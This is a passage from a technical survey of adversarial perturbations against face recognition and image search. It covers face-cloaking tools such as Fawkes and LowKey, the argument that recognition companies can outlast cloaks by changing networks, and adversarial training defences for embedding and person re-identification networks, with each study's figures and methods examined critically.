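In a wider test with six celebrities, protection increased with the amplification factor. At a factor of 1.8, the right person was among the top three results for 96% of pictures on Face++, 95% on Amazon's service and 78% on Microsoft's. At a factor of 5, the figures were 54%, 55% and 16%. In a survey, 40% of respondents were willing to post at least one of the perturbed portraits they saw, but those portraits had factors of only 1.4 to 2.4. Many of these perturbations may have been too weak to protect anyone reliably, although they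 were made with a different surrogate from the one used in the celebrity test.

### Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, cloak the gallery. Their software first picks another person whose embeddings are very different from the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photographs x with a photograph x_T of that person and looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖f(x + δ) − f(x_T)‖ + λ · max(0, D(x, x + δ) − ρ)

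D measures how different the two pictures look, and λ sets the penalty when D exceeds the limit ρ. If a company trains a model on these photographs, the model learns to associate the user with the wrong part of the embedding space. The embedding of a clean picture of the user is then closer to somebody else's embeddings. The protection requires other people in the system, and it rose from 68% with two people to over 99% with more than six.

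The surrogates were four networks, combining two architectures with two face datasets. Cloaks gave complete protection if the company used the same network as the user, but did less well on other networks. Shan and colleagues recovered at least 95% protection by computing the cloaks on adversarially trained surrogates. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to each of three commercial services and tested 32 clean ones. The table shows the share of clean photographs that the services failed to recognize:

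| Service | Cloak from ordinary surrogate | Cloak from adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

Results from one person are weak evidence about a tool meant for everyone. In a separate test, leaving more than 15% of the user's photographs uncloaked reduced protection to below 39%.

### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that large face search systems do not train on each person's photographs, as Fawkes assumes, but compare embeddings from a fixed network. Their cloak x′ maximizes

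(1/2n) Σ [‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)‖² + ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(G(x′))‖²] − β · LPIPS(x, x′)

The sum runs over n = 4 surrogates: two architectures, each trained with two losses. G blurs the picture slightly so that the cloak does not depend on very fine detail. LPIPS measures the visible change, and there is no fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked the gallery photographs of 100 people. For the Amazon test, the gallery also held a million pictures of strangers. The table shows how often each service recognized a clean photograph of a cloaked person:

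| Cloak | Amazon, first result | Amazon, first 50 results | Microsoft, first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

These results for Fawkes are far worse than those its developers reported, and they come from 100 people instead of one. Fawkes made almost no difference for an investigator who looks through 50 candidates.

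LowKey worked less well on full-size photographs, which the services crop and shrink themselves. In a test with ten people, Amazon's service still returned the right person among its first 50 results in 32.5% of searches at LowKey's strongest setting, although Microsoft's service recognized nobody. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that a specially built system might get around the cloak.

### The later-model objection

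All these tests used the recognition systems of the day. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that gallery cloaks cannot give lasting protection, for these reasons:

1. A user cannot change a photograph after a company has copied it. Deleting the post or installing a better cloak does not affect the company's copy.
2. The company acts second. It can replace or retrain its network at any time and compute new embeddings for every picture it has stored.
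3. Faces change slowly. A system that knows someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30, so old pictures remain useful and the company can ignore newer ones with better cloaks.
4. Cloaking tools are public, whereas the company's network is secret. The company can study the cloak, but the user cannot check whether it works.

A cloak therefore has to transfer to every network the company might adopt while the user's face stays recognizable, and the company needs only one network that resists it. Carlini (2022), a co-author, described this in a talk as a difference in the order of quantifiers. Research on adversarial perturbations usually shows that for every model there is a perturbation that fools it (∀ model ∃ perturbation). A cloak needs a single perturbation that fools all models (∃ perturbation ∀ models), which is a much stronger requirement.

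Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exempt attacks on the query, because in those attacks the company has to commit to a network first and the user can adapt to it. This reasoning holds for someone who walks past a camera wearing a printed pattern, but not for a picture cloaked with Face-Off, since a platform that keeps the picture can run a newer network on it years later.

### Testing the objection

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people, they cloaked all of that person's gallery photographs, then matched the person's clean test photographs to the nearest stored embedding. On an ordinary network trained on the WebFace dataset, the cloaks raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

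They then simulated a company that adapts to the cloaks. They ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of up to 265 other people and trained the network to recognize the clean and cloaked versions as the same person. Afterwards, cloak users were no harder to recognize than anyone else. This is easier than general adversarial training because the company only has to resist perturbations that already exist. A separate detector, trained on 25 people, identified cloaked photographs of 20 others with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked pictures when it also has clean ones.

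A company can defeat face cloaks by switching recognition networks, even if it knows nothing about cloaks. The original Fawkes, version 0.3 from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on its own surrogate, the WebFace network. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate and worked on three older networks, but failed on MagFace and on a version of CLIP adapted to faces. LowKey worked on MagFace and failed only on the adapted CLIP.

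The release dates weaken this evidence that cloaks fail against newer models. CLIP came out in January 2021 and MagFace in March, both before Fawkes 1.0, and LowKey succeeded on MagFace, which is newer than LowKey. The results show that cloaks fail on networks unlike their surrogates, whether or not those networks are newer. This makes little difference to the user, because the company can use a newer or an older network.

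Ordinary fine-tuning on faces gave CLIP over 95% accuracy but removed most of its resistance to the cloaks. To keep that resistance, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had to blend the weights, taking 60% from the fine-tuned network and 40% from the original. The blend was 92% accurate, with an error rate of 16% for LowKey users. A company unaware of cloaks would have had less reason to accept the lower accuracy. But one that knew about them could avoid most of the loss by running an accurate network first and the resistant one only when the best match is weak. With MagFace as the accurate network, this combination matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy on clean photographs and still resisted the cloaks.

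The clearest evidence about time comes from ImageNet classifiers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 16 on four networks available in 2015 and tested them on later ones. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Published | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 77% | 11% |
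| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ECA-ResNet-101 | October 2019 | 81% | 34% |
| Vision transformer | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

Transfer weakens unevenly over five years, and the perturbations still lower the newest network's accuracy by 26 points. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the attack nearly ineffective on later models. That description fits the top-five accuracy (97% clean and 86% perturbed for the transformer) better than it fits these figures.

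Face-Off provides a small counterexample. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues submitted their 2018 pictures to the same three services in August 2020, the perturbations still worked to varying degrees. But the test covered only one pair of celebrities, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they had replaced their networks since 2018.

### Can better cloaks keep up?

Shan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that Fawkes was not future-proof, but expected cloaks to improve along with recognition systems. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the developers reported in early 2021 that Microsoft's service appeared to have been trained against Fawkes, and they quickly updated the tool. Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) lists ArcFace surrogates and a random choice among models as the main changes.

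An update helps only with photographs the user has not yet posted. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a person's pictures with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0. The error rate on version 1.0's surrogate model was 6%, compared with 100% when version 1.0 was used on all the pictures. The 500,000 people who had downloaded the tool by April 2021 could not restore their protection by updating it.

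Making secret random choices for each user's cloak might stop a company from learning the cloak from examples, but no existing tool did this effectively, and it would not help if the company switched to a different network. Larger perturbations can help for a while. When Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes on a very robust network, protection fell to 64%, but a more visible cloak restored it to 100%.

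Even a perfect cloak protects less well when clean photographs of the user are available. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one unprotected picture could greatly reduce protection, and most people already have some online. Shan and colleagues suggest using a second account to post pictures of somebody else, perturbed so that their embeddings resemble those of the user's clean photographs. This kept protection above 87% with up to 31% of the user's photographs uncloaked, provided that the user knew the company's network. *FoggySight*, another scheme from 2020, has people perturb photographs to protect one another. A company can avoid such decoys by using only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

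### Raised costs and partial protection

A cloak may still be worthwhile if it increases the resources needed for recognition. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*, point out that these tools are meant to counter systems that process millions of people, not an investigator pursuing one person. A large operator might ignore a few cloak users if finding them took a lot of resources.

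The available figures suggest that retraining a recognition model on cloaked photographs would take little computing time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues retrained their network in 500 steps of 32 pictures each. LowKey takes about 32 seconds per photograph on one graphics card, so making 10,000 training examples would take about 89 hours. A company that upgrades its network for other reasons has to recompute its embeddings anyway. Switching to the retrained network would be impractical only if the company had kept the embeddings and deleted the pictures, but face search systems often show users the matching photograph, which suggests that they keep the pictures.

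Partial protection is also less effective against repeated searches. If each clean picture of a LowKey user had an independent 2.4% chance of putting them in the first 50 results, ten pictures would give a 22% chance of at least one success. At the 32.5% rate measured for full-size photographs, the chance would be 98%. Pictures of one person are not independent, so the real figures would be lower, but a tracker with a video has many attempts. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who trust a cloak will post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. Even temporary protection helps people who would have posted them anyway.

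### Cloaks tested in 2025 and 2026

A company can also weaken a cloak without changing its network. Fan and colleagues studied query cloaks against a tracker who starts with one photograph of a person and adds every newly recognized picture to the gallery. Once the gallery contains a few cloaked pictures, later ones match them, because the same tool has altered them all in similar ways. Against this tracker, Clip2Protect, which disguises faces with generated make-up, protected fewer than 20% of pictures. Some ordinary systems already work this way. For example, Wenger and colleagues report that US border authorities add travellers' pictures to a larger database as reference images.

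Fan and colleagues' own cloak, DivTrackee, varies the face that guides each edit and penalizes similarity to the user's earlier cloaked pictures. They report that it improves protection by more than 40%. However, DivTrackee cannot change pictures the tracker already has.

Users can also lose protection when a system uses a different face detector, as Croft and colleagues measured. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not test this effect because their experiments used faces that were already cropped and aligned.

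Recent evaluations still rely on older recognition networks. *AuraMask* (2026), which makes cloaks that look like decorative photo filters, compares them with Fawkes and LowKey on networks such as ArcFace, FaceNet and VGGFace2. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) tests cloaks computed on ArcFace against six networks, including ArcFace itself, CosFace and a MobileNet. AdvCloak, an earlier method in that comparison, had an average protection rate of 65.7% when the search returned one result and 54.6% when it returned five. These figures measure transfer between established networks and don't show how well a cloak posted in 2020 or 2021 would work on a recognition model trained in 2025 or 2026.

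## Adversarial training of embedding networks and its effect on transferred attacks

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could train a face network to resist cloaks because the perturbations already existed, but the operator of a search or re-identification system usually has to prepare for perturbations that nobody has made yet. The standard defence is adversarial training. The developer repeatedly computes new perturbations against the current network and trains it to give correct results on the perturbed images.

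Adversarial training is much more effective when the perturbations are recomputed throughout training. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier defences on Market-1501 under a white-box attack with a budget of 8. An undefended network kept an mAP of 0.2%, one trained with a fixed set of perturbed images added to its data kept 0.3%, and one trained with recomputed perturbations kept 8.6%.

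### Why worst-case triplets can make all embeddings collapse

For classifiers, Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a problem with two nested steps:

min over θ of the average of [ max over r of L(x + r, y; θ) ]

The inner step of adversarial training looks for the perturbation r that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the network's weights θ to lower that loss. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues replaced the classification loss with the triplet loss and perturbed the anchor image, but the training always diverged. Their 2021 paper describes this failure as collapse, in which the network gives every image nearly the same embedding.

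Zhou and colleagues blame training examples that are too hard. A short calculation shows why such examples make collapse attractive. Their version of the triplet loss, with a margin m of 0.2, is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

Distances between embeddings of length 1 range from 0 to 2, so a perturbation that moves the anchor a far from the positive p and onto the negative n can raise the loss to almost 2.2. If the network collapses, giving all images the same embedding, both distances are zero, so the loss is 0.2 for every triplet and no perturbation can raise it. As long as attacks bring the anchor closer to the negative than to the positive in most triplets, the network can lower its loss by collapsing, even though this makes it useless for search.

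Adversarial training is also harder to apply to embedding networks than to classifiers, because a classification loss depends on one image and its label, while a triplet loss depends on three images, each of which appears in many triplets. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* that solving the nested problem exactly would require perturbing the whole training set at once, so they perturb one member of each pair or triplet instead.

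### The embedding-shifted triplet

The first defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed avoids the triplet loss when computing perturbations. Every attack on a ranking has to move an embedding a long way, whatever its goal, so they train the network on images whose embeddings have moved as far as possible:

1. For each of the three images in a triplet, use PGD to find the perturbation that takes its embedding farthest from where it started.
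2. Replace all three images with their perturbed versions.
3. Compute the ordinary triplet loss on them and update the network.

This training converges, but the gradients can be misleading because the perturbations can move the three embeddings in any direction. For example, the anchor, positive and negative might start at 0, 20 and 50 degrees, and the perturbations might move them to 110, −40 and 70 degrees. The loss then pushes the negative away from the anchor, back towards 20 and 0 degrees, where the clean positive and anchor are. The direction of the error can also change from one round to the next.

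The method also wastes training examples. If the positive lies 20 degrees from the anchor and the negative 25, the loss is about 0.11 and the network should learn to separate them better. But if the perturbation happens to move the negative to 120 degrees while the anchor and positive stay close together, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet.

### The anti-collapse triplet

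In 2021, Zhou and colleagues replaced this method with one that moves the embeddings in a known direction:

1. Leave the anchor clean.
2. Use PGD to perturb the positive and the negative together, so that the distance between their embeddings becomes as small as possible.
3. Compute the triplet loss on the clean anchor and the two perturbed images, and update the network to separate them.

If the attack succeeds completely, the positive and the negative have the same embedding v. The loss is then d(a, v) − d(a, v) + m = m, wherever v is. The triangle inequality also shows what happens on the way there. The distances from the anchor to the two images can't differ by more than the distance between those images, so

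m − d(p, n) ≤ L ≤ m + d(p, n)

As the attack shrinks d(p, n), the loss moves towards the margin of 0.2, rising for easy triplets and falling for very hard ones. A successful attack leaves the loss at 0.2, the same as in a collapsed network, so collapsing no longer lowers the loss. The network can get below 0.2 only by keeping the positive closer to the anchor than the negative is.

The gradients also have the correct direction. With the anchor at 0 degrees, if the attack moves the positive from 20 degrees and the negative from 50 degrees so that both are at 35 degrees, the loss pulls the positive back towards the anchor and pushes the negative away from it.

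Zhou and colleagues tested their explanation of the first method's weaknesses by correcting each weakness separately. The table gives results on Fashion-MNIST with a perturbation budget of 77. The mis-ranking attack tries to rank other classes above the correct one. The last column gives the average similarity between a perturbed query and a random target image the attacker tries to match.

| Training method | Recall at 1, clean | Recall at 1, mis-ranking attack | Similarity to random target after attack |
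|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 0.8% | 0.993 |
| Embedding-shifted triplet | 78.6% | 22.4% | 0.955 |
| The same, with a clean anchor | 79.8% | 49.4% | 0.701 |
| The same, with a margin of 0.8 | 77.1% | 53.5% | 0.232 |
| Direct penalty on the shift | 71.2% | 49.6% | 0.964 |
| Anti-collapse triplet | 79.4% | 66.2% | 0.216 |

A clean anchor makes the gradients more reliable, and a larger margin keeps more triplets in use. Each change more than doubled recall under attack, which supports the explanation, but neither matched the anti-collapse triplet.

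The network trained with the direct penalty shows why a small shift isn't enough. An attacker could move its embeddings by an average distance of only 0.022, yet perturbed queries had a similarity of 0.964 to random targets, equivalent to a distance of 0.27. Since the attack barely moved the embeddings, random images must have had a similarity of about 0.96 already. The network had learned to resist large shifts partly by crowding its embeddings together, as Zhou and colleagues suspected.

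### The cost in clean accuracy

On photographs, both defences cost much more accuracy than on small clothing pictures. The table gives white-box results for a ResNet-18 on CUB-200-2011, the bird dataset, at a budget of 8:

| Measure | Undefended | Embedding-shifted triplet | Anti-collapse triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1, clean | 53.9% | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| mAP, clean | 26.1% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
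| Random candidate raised by candidate attack, from 50% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| Top candidate lowered by candidate attack | 100.0% | 97.9% | 37.7% |
| Random candidate raised by query attack, from 50% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 15.1% |
| Top candidate lowered by query attack | 99.9% | 97.3% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 1, largest-shift attack | 0.0% | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| Recall at 1, mis-ranking attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

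The embedding-shifted triplet ruined search accuracy and gave almost no protection. The anti-collapse triplet did protect the network. A seller with full access to it could raise a random picture only to about position 900 in a gallery of some 5,900, instead of to the top. But it also halved the accuracy of ordinary searches.

The defence increases the total number of correct first results only when attacks are common. If an attacker perturbs a share s of queries with the largest-shift attack, the undefended network answers 53.9(1 − s)% of all queries correctly, and the defended one answers 27.5(1 − s) + 11.1s%. The two are equal when s is about 70%. On Stanford Online Products, where the anti-collapse triplet lowered clean recall from 62.9% to 47.5% and gave 21.2% recall under the same attack, the break-even share is about 42%. An operator may still want the defence even if attacks are rarer,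 when a single successful attack would do serious harm.

The choice of training triplets shifts the balance between accuracy and protection. One rule favouring triplets whose positive and negative start farther apart gave a clean recall of 39.4% on the bird pictures, but an attacker could raise a random candidate's rank to 6.8%. With a rule that picks negatives only slightly farther away than the positive, clean recall fell to 20.3%, but the attacker could raise the candidate only to 21.0%. Zhou and colleagues explain that a positive and a negative are easier to pull together if they start close, so the network is trained more on separating them.

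The strength of the training attack matters for the same reason. When Zhou and colleagues replaced PGD with a single gradient step, which is much faster, the anti-collapse network reached a clean recall of 31.4%, but its recall under the largest-shift attack was only 5.6%, half that with PGD.

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, made the difficulty of the training triplets adjustable. They define a triplet's hardness as H = d(a, p) − d(a, n) and perturb the images only until H reaches a chosen level. With the anchor at 0 degrees, the positive at 20 and the negative at 50, H starts at about −0.50. Keeping H there gives ordinary training, and raising it as far as possible gives the worst-case training that tends to collapse. The anti-collapse triplet brings H close to 0. Zhou and Patel take the level from a harder clean triplet or raise it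 gradually during training, so that the network first learns a usable embedding. They report better robustness and clean accuracy than the earlier defences.

Panum and colleagues found a much smaller cost, but against a weaker attack. Their budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and their test attack ran for only five rounds. During training they perturbed only the positive, in a single step from a random starting point, because training can become unstable if a perturbed image comes too close to a negative. The table gives recall at 1 for ResNet-50 networks trained with the contrastive loss:

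| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| CARS196 | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Stanford Online Products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |

On the product photographs, this defence would raise the overall share of correct first results if the attacker perturbed more than about 9% of the queries. Protection against very small perturbations therefore sacrifices fairly little accuracy on unperturbed queries. The choice of loss function also matters, because a network trained with the triplet loss reached only 39.3% under attack on the same dataset.

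### Does white-box resistance imply resistance to transfer?

In all of these tests, the attacker has access to the victim model. Zhou and colleagues argue that testing transferred and universal perturbations is unnecessary because these are harder to find than a perturbation computed for one image on the victim itself, so a network that resists the easier attacks should also resist the harder ones. Their empirical robustness score leaves these perturbations out and averages ten measurements from nine white-box attacks, with each measurement scaled from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). On the bird pictures, the undefended network scores 3.8, the embedding-shifted triplet 5.3 and the anti-collapse triplet 33.9.

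Part of this argument is true by definition. Let J be the attacker's success on the victim model, and let r′ be a perturbation computed on a surrogate. If r′ is within the budget, then

J(x + r′) ≤ max over r of J(x + r)

No transferred perturbation can do better than the best possible white-box perturbation, but researchers measure the one PGD finds, which may be weaker. This limit also applies only to perturbations within the tested budget and to the goal that J measures.

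PGD can make a network look more robust than it is if training makes the loss almost flat around each image without removing the harmful perturbations a little farther away. PGD then has no useful direction to follow, but an attacker may still find those perturbations with a surrogate whose gradients work normally. Weak tests can also overstate robustness. Panum and colleagues found that VisualPhishNet, which detects fake websites by their appearance, was less robust under their attack than its developers had reported. Their own test used five rounds and may also overstate robustness, although they tried a second type of attack as well. Zhou and colleagues used 32 rounds, and their attacks on Fashion-MNIST generally grew stronger as the budget increased, which suggests that the gradients were usable. Transferred attacks are a good check, because one that beats the white-box attack shows that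 the white-box attack missed something.

Protection also weakens quickly as the budget grows. For the anti-collapse network on bird pictures, an attacker with a budget of 2 could raise a random candidate from 50% to 39.0% in the ranking and lower a top candidate to 5.4%. A budget of 8 changed these positions to 15.5% and 37.7%. Many attacks designed to transfer use budgets of 10 to 32, and printed patches have no limit per pixel, so a white-box result at 8 does not bound their effect.

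The goal has to match as well. The robustness score covers raising and lowering candidates, matching a random target and several kinds of mis-ranking, but not changing the order of five products or making one image rank first for many unknown queries. Zhou and colleagues reason that it is harder to raise a candidate for many queries than for one. That holds for the candidate's average rank, but an inserted image can rank poorly on average and still come first in some searches.

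The largest average shift on the anti-collapse bird network was 0.82, or about 48 degrees. If a face matcher with a threshold of 72.5 degrees were equally robust, a typical perturbed photograph would still match its own original. But if the stored photograph were a different one of the same person, 53 degrees away before the attack, a 48-degree shift in a suitable direction would be more than enough to prevent a match.

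Averaging across attacks can also give a high score to a network that has failed completely. One embedding-shifted network in the bird tests, trained with another rule for choosing triplets, had a clean recall of only 6.3%. An attack could move its embeddings by only 0.013, and perturbed queries had a similarity of 1.000 to random targets, so the network had almost certainly collapsed. It still scored 20.6, while an anti-collapse network trained with the same rule had a clean recall of 18.5% and scored 12.6. Nearly half of the collapsed network's score came from the measurement of the shift.

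### Transferred ranking attacks on defended digit networks

In their 2020 transfer test on MNIST, Zhou and colleagues trained three ordinary copies of C2F1 and two defended with the embedding-shifted triplet ("defended A" and "defended B"). The table gives the candidate's average rank percentile after a candidate attack.

| Surrogate | Victim model | Raised, from 50% | Lowered, from about 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
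| Ordinary | The same network (white-box) | 2.1–2.7% | 88.1–93.7% |
| Ordinary | Other ordinary copies | 22.6–27.9% | 9.4–13.5% |
| Ordinary | Defended A | 44.5–45.3% | 3.2–3.4% |
| Defended B | Ordinary copies | 36.8–37.3% | 8.4–9.2% |
| Defended B | Defended A | 39.6% | 4.9% |
| Defended B | The same network (white-box) | 30.3% | 7.0% |

Perturbations from ordinary copies raised a candidate by about 5 percentage points on defended A, compared with 22 to 27 on other ordinary copies, so the defence removed roughly 80% of the effect. In the main MNIST experiment, the defended network's clean recall at 1 was 98.3%, compared with 99.1% without the defence. Here, unlike in the bird experiments, the defence greatly reduced transfer with almost no loss of clean recall.

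An attacker can recover some of the effectiveness lost to adversarial training by using a defended surrogate. Perturbations from defended B raised the candidate on defended A by 10.4 points, about twice as much as those from ordinary copies. Defended B was the worse surrogate for attacking the ordinary copies. Testing with only ordinary surrogates may therefore make a defended network look safer than it is.

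The transferred attacks on the defended copies were also weaker than the white-box attack on defended B, as expected if the gradients are not hidden. But this was again a closed-set test on digits. Zhou and colleagues ran no such test on photographs, and in 2021 they still listed transfer to well-defended networks as future work.

### Defended face networks

Two tests of face cloaks also involve defended victim models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues retrained their network on images from both cloaking tools, so its success doesn't show how well it would work against a new one.

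Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes on a very robust network, which weakened the cloak's effect, but making the cloak more visible restored it. A white-box test at the original strength would not have ruled out this recovery.

### Unseen attacks on re-identification networks

The 2025 defence by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues addresses problems specific to re-identification. Some people appear in far more training pictures than others, and many pictures are nearly identical frames from one camera. Developers also discard the classification layer after training, which may remove some of the robustness. To check this, the team adversarially trained a ResNet-18 to classify small images, then retrained only its last layer on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, so most of the robustness was in the layers that produce the embedding.

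Their training method works as follows:

1. A diffusion model generates extra pictures of people who have few, and of people seen mostly by one camera.
2. PGD moves each training picture away from pictures of the same person and towards the most distant other person in the batch, with a budget of 5.
3. The method scales each perturbation at random, to between 30 and 105% of its original size, and slightly changes the identity label to reflect the person the picture moved towards.
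4. A second network tries to tell the embeddings of clean and perturbed pictures apart, and the re-identification network learns to prevent this.
5. Each batch splits into two parts. The method takes a trial step on one part and uses the other to check whether the step also helps with pictures outside the first part.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues call the result "dual-invariant" because the embedding should change little between clean and perturbed pictures, and should also work for people who were not in the training data. They tested the network with the attack used in training and with two others. The self-metric attack moves a query away from its own clean embedding, and metric IFGSM is an older iterative attack on distances. The table gives white-box mAP for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 at a budget of 8:

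| Training | Clean | Training attack | Self-metric attack | Metric IFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Earlier adversarial training, published figures | 69.7% | 8.6% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Adversarial training, their own baseline | 67.2% | 28.4% | 45.4% | 34.0% |
| Dual-invariant defence | 68.5% | 32.0% | 50.1% | 37.6% |

The defence keeps more of its accuracy under the two unseen attacks than under the one used in training. This is weaker evidence of general protection than it seems, because both unseen attacks also did less harm to every other network in the table. The defence has not been tested against an unseen attack that is stronger than its training attack.

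Most of the improvement over earlier work also comes from the baseline. It uses the same training attack as the earlier method but reached 28.4%, compared with the published 8.6%, so other training settings must matter a great deal. The new components added 3.6 points but made training slower. One pass through the training data took 546 seconds with the full method, compared with 329 for the baseline and 21 for ordinary training.

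The defence protects less well on images from unfamiliar cameras. When Zhou, Zhao and colleagues trained the defended network on Market-1501 and tested it on DukeMTMC, the attack used in training lowered its mAP from 19.1% to 6.2%. The network kept about a third of its clean score, compared with almost half on Market-1501. The defence also reduced accuracy on clean images, by an amount that varied between datasets. On MSMT17, the largest of their datasets, it halved the clean mAP, from 48.1% to 23.4%.

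Their supplementary tests include transferred attacks. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues computed the same three attacks on ordinarily trained surrogates and submitted the pictures to the defended ResNet-50. The table gives the mAP after the most harmful of the three:

| Surrogate | Adversarial training baseline | Dual-invariant defence |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| OSNet | 65.3% | 67.0% |
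| ResNet-18 | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| APNet | 64.8% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Vision transformer | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| The victim itself (white-box) | 28.4% | 32.0% |

The defended network lost at most 6 points under the transferred attacks, compared with more than 36 under the white-box attack. The baseline lost at most 7 points under the transferred attacks, so ordinary adversarial training already provides nearly all of the resistance to them. The vision transformer was the best surrogate by a clear margin, even though the victim is a convolutional network.

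These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because all the surrogates were undefended and none of the attacks used a method for improving transfer. The digit experiments suggest that a defended surrogate would work better. A test with MTGA, which removed most of the mAP of undefended models at the same perturbation budget, would be much more informative.

The transfer test also has no undefended victim for comparison. An ordinary ResNet-50 starts with an mAP of 78.5%, 10 points higher than the defended one. If the vision transformer's perturbations lowered the ordinary network's mAP by fewer than 16 points, it would still be above the defended network's 62.6% under attack. MTGA's results on other undefended models suggest that a strong transferred attack would probably lower it by more than that, but the simple attacks used here might not.

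### Encoders for general image search

Developers can also apply adversarial training to the public encoders behind many image search systems. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests retrieval with adversarially trained CLIP networks. The attacker has access to the encoder being tested, so the results measure resistance to white-box attacks. The same questions about budget and goal apply to any conclusion about transfer.

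Processing the query before the search is a defence that takes less compute than adversarial training. Blurring restored most of the accuracy in the DINOv2 tests by Belousov and colleagues, but the attackers did not expect it. The main advantage of an adversarially trained encoder is that it does not depend on keeping such a step secret.
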